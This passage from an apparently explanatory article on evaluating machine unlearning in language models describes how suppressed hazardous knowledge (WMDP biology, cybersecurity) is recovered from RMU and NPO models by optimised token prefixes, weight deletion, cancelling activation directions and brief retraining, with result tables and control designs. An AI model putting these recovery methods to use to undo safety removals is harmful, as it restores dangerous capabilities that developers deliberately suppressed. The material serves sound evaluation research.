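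The rule is a simplification, but it explains how a probe can fail to find knowledge that other tests recover. Deeb and Roger make the same point about RMU, noting that probes fail to find the knowledge but people have extracted it by other means. Jang and colleagues therefore go beyond their evidence when they describe RMU's removal of knowledge as robust, because they tested it with different prompts and probes, both of which leave RMU's three altered layers in place.

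### Intervening in the model

The next tests try to undo the suppression directly, and Łucki and colleagues used three. The first places an optimised string of tokens before the question. The second deletes a small share of the weights, 0.9% in the case of RMU, chosen because they matter for the hazardous texts but not for general questions. The third finds the direction in which unlearning has shifted the activations at each layer and cancels it while the model runs.

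They also retrained the models on a few texts. All scores are percentages on WMDP biology, where the base model scores 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Optimised tokens before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Cancelling directions | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Retraining on 10 texts to be kept | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
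| Retraining on 5 forget-set texts | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

Cancelling directions restored the RMU model completely. It got about 440 more questions right, and the intervention probably didn't supply those answers. It cancels the same directions for every question, so it can't indicate that one answer is B and the next is D.

Łucki and colleagues calculated the directions using the base model, which can answer the questions, so information about the answers may have leaked into the test. They therefore repeated the test using only the unlearned model and harmless text. Accuracy still rose to between 52.5% and 54.6%.

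An intervention may fail to recover retained knowledge because the evaluator chose the wrong target or damaged the model. Cancelling directions in the NPO model gave 23.4% on the cybersecurity questions, but it also reduced the model's MMLU score to 25.6%, about what guessing would give, so the low cybersecurity score doesn't show that the knowledge was gone. Cancelling the direction at a single layer instead gave 35.0% on cybersecurity and 55.4% on MMLU. The evaluator should therefore measure general ability after every intervention and also run the same intervention on a model that lacks the knowledge.

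### Retraining on a few texts

The last two rows of the table show results after retraining, which changes the weights. Retraining on five texts from the forget set raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, only two points below the base model. Retraining on ten texts from the retain set, which contains unrelated material the model should keep, gave 61.6%. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* describes the five texts as coming from the retain set, but according to Łucki and colleagues, they came from the forget set.

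The difference matters because a model could learn some of the answers from forget-set texts. The RMU model can't have learned many this way, since it gained about 410 correct answers from five scientific abstracts, which are too few to contain that much of the test. The ten retain-set texts are still better evidence of retained knowledge, because they cover general biology and shouldn't contain the tested facts.

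Neither result rules out that retraining made the model better at taking the test. A model that doesn't know the subject can reach 40% on these questions using cues and general knowledge. Łucki and colleagues did not retrain a model that had never learned the subject, so they can't say how much of the rise came from better test-taking. Even so, 62% is far above 40%, and it would be a strange coincidence if better guessing alone had raised the score almost exactly to the base model's.

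These results are from 2024 and cover the methods of that time. NPO held up better than RMU but did more damage. Before any retraining, NPO had lowered the MMLU score from the base model's 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU had lowered it to 57.1%.

### Retraining on separate facts

Deeb and Roger's test, also from 2024, deals with the danger of re-teaching by separating the facts used in retraining from the facts in the test. It works as follows:

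1. Collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Divide them at random into five groups of 157. Four groups form the training split T, with 628 facts, and the fifth is the test split V.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T, with the correct answers.
5. Measure its accuracy on V.
6. Do the same retraining and measurement with the original model.

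If unlearning has only trained the model to suppress its knowledge, retraining on T may reverse that suppression for V as well. Because T contains no information about the answers in V, any answers the model recovers must come from its weights. An attacker can also retrain on T for a long time, whereas a test that retrains on the forgotten facts has to stop early to avoid re-teaching them.

The result is the recovery rate:

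recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining / accuracy of the original model on V after retraining.

They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts from Llama 3 8B, but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test it. They tuned each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. Three of their sets held facts from the model's original training: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and the 785 WMDP questions that remained after they removed duplicates and questions that tested skill. On all three sets, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. They got a similar result with the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, where retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy.

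Random incorrect answers, the method that trains on false statements, was no exception. Retraining brought the model's accuracy back close to the original level.

The fourth set contained invented names with random birth years, which the team first taught the model. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on random incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by a short extra round of training are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. Unlearning tests that use invented facts may therefore overstate how well a method removes knowledge from the original training.

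The 35% overstates recovery because the formula doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. If the original model gets nearly every birth year right, a model that guesses already has a recovery rate of about 25%. The 88% also overstates recovery slightly. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the unlearned model has kept about 80% of the original's margin over chance.

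The birth-year result also shows that the retraining test depends heavily on the facts being independent. In an earlier version of the set, a few names were listed twice with different years, and retraining appeared to recover the information. After the team replaced those duplicates, retraining no longer appeared to recover it for two of the three methods.

Even if T and V are independent, accuracy on V could rise without any retained knowledge after training on random incorrect answers, because the false statements covered both sets. Retraining on T could teach the model to choose whichever option those statements left out. The low recovery for birth years suggests that this effect contributed little there. To rule it out, an evaluator would put a model that never learned the facts through the same unlearning and retraining.

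### When the test adds what it finds

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* argues more broadly that a test that changes the model or its input may add the information it then detects, so a high score afterward wouldn't prove that unlearning had failed.

The paper's main retraining experiment uses ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 invented authors in TOFU. The model, Phi-1.5, came out before TOFU existed, so it can't have learned about these authors. The team trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Facts about one invented author shouldn't help with questions about another, but accuracy on the held-out questions rose considerably.

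The paper describes this as information about the forget set. The model could also have learned the style of the questions, since many of TOFU's wrong options are easy to spot. Leakage is another possibility, because each author has ten questions and the held-out set is separate only if all of an author's questions stay on the same side of the split. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who had retrained an unlearned model on these questions would have mistaken the rise for recovered knowledge.

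In the second experiment, the team trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to memorise the WMDP biology test. They then used this copy and seven of the questions to optimise a string of tokens. Adding this string before the questions raised the ordinary base model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The base model had not undergone unlearning, so the gain did not come from undoing suppression.

The paper supports this with a calculation. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Listing the correct letters for 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits. The string that Łucki and colleagues used would therefore be long enough to encode these answers.

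A string with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them, though. Łucki and colleagues optimised their string on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, so it can hardly have contained the answers to the other 1,267. It is also unclear how the answers to the whole test could have passed from the memorising copy into a string through seven questions. The string may instead have helped a small model use cues, or show knowledge that the plain prompt didn't bring out. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It does show that such a string can add 14 points without reversing any unlearning, so a rise measured without a control is hard to interpret.

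### The same test on an ignorant model

Running the same test on a comparable model that never learned the facts answers the objection. If the test supplies facts, cues or practice with the format, it should supply them to that model too, so only the difference between the two models' results is evidence of retained knowledge.

Here is an invented example with 157 questions in V:

| Model | Before retraining on T | After retraining on T |
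| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70% | 72% |
| Unlearned | 25% | 60% |
| Control that never learned the facts | 25% | 32% |

The unlearned model gains 35 points and the control gains 7, so retraining alone doesn't account for about 28 points of the unlearned model's gain. With 157 questions, the 95% interval for the difference between 60% and 32% runs from about 17 to 39 points, so the unlearned model had almost certainly kept some of the knowledge.

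The control's accuracy, 32%, also replaces 25% as the baseline. By the usual formula, the unlearned model retained about (0.60 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.32), or 41%, of the answers in V, and perhaps more that retraining failed to bring out. Its recovery rate is 60/72, or 83%, but the same calculation gives the control a rate of 32/72, or 44%, although it had nothing to recover. Measured from the control, the unlearned model regained 28 of a possible 40 points, or 70%.

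If the control had reached 55%, the same 60% would be weak evidence of retained knowledge. The difference would be 5 points, with an interval from about −6 to 16, so the test itself could account for the rise.

Deeb and Roger ran this control on a model that had never seen the birth years and got 31.2%. That is 49 correct answers out of 157, the top of the range for guessing. They tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes through T, and kept the highest result. Taking the highest of several noisy scores also raises the result for a model that is only guessing, so the control has to go through the same selection as the model being tested.

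The control is easy to get for facts that developers invent, because the evaluator can use the model from before it was taught those facts. For WMDP biology, the released filtered models can be the control, as they were in O'Brien and colleagues' own retraining tests. For most other subjects, the evaluator has to use an older or smaller model, which may respond differently to the same retraining.

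### Newer methods and failed retraining

So far, newer methods have the same problem. Dang and colleagues tested variants of RMU that replace the random direction with one linked to a concept such as truthfulness. One variant lowered Mistral-7B's combined biology and cybersecurity score from 55.7% to 25.0%. But they write that their method may not truly erase the knowledge, and that the resulting models don't withstand the kinds of tests Łucki and colleagues used.

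In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared six unlearning methods from the gradient-ascent, NPO and random-label families on forgotten scientific abstracts and program code. A version of gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on this material from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. One round of retraining brought it back to about 77%, but the retraining used the entire forget set, so it may have taught the material again. The same retraining would also improve a model that never saw the abstracts, and we can't distinguish recovery from learning without knowing by how much.

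Their experiments with repeated unlearning requests are more informative because they also included retraining on related and unrelated texts. Models recovered more slowly with these texts than with the forget set. Some models had collapsed on both forgotten and retained material. Retraining restored them, but new prompts, worked examples and compression of the weights did not. A model can therefore fail every test milder than retraining and still have most of its knowledge.

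Other models did not recover after retraining. That isn't evidence that unlearning removed only the targeted knowledge, since these models had also lost material they were supposed to keep. When retraining fails, the evaluator should check that the model can still learn and answer questions on other subjects.

Even in a healthy model, failed retraining doesn't prove that the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger tested their method on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it the birth years using only the lower half of its layers, then unlearned some of them using only the upper half, so the facts had to remain in the lower half. Accuracy on the forgotten years fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birth years stayed at 82%. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the forgotten years to 83%. The test worked even though unlearning had suppressed particular people's birth years rather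 than birth years in general. But they expect it to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, because undoing the suppression of the facts in T would not restore those in V.
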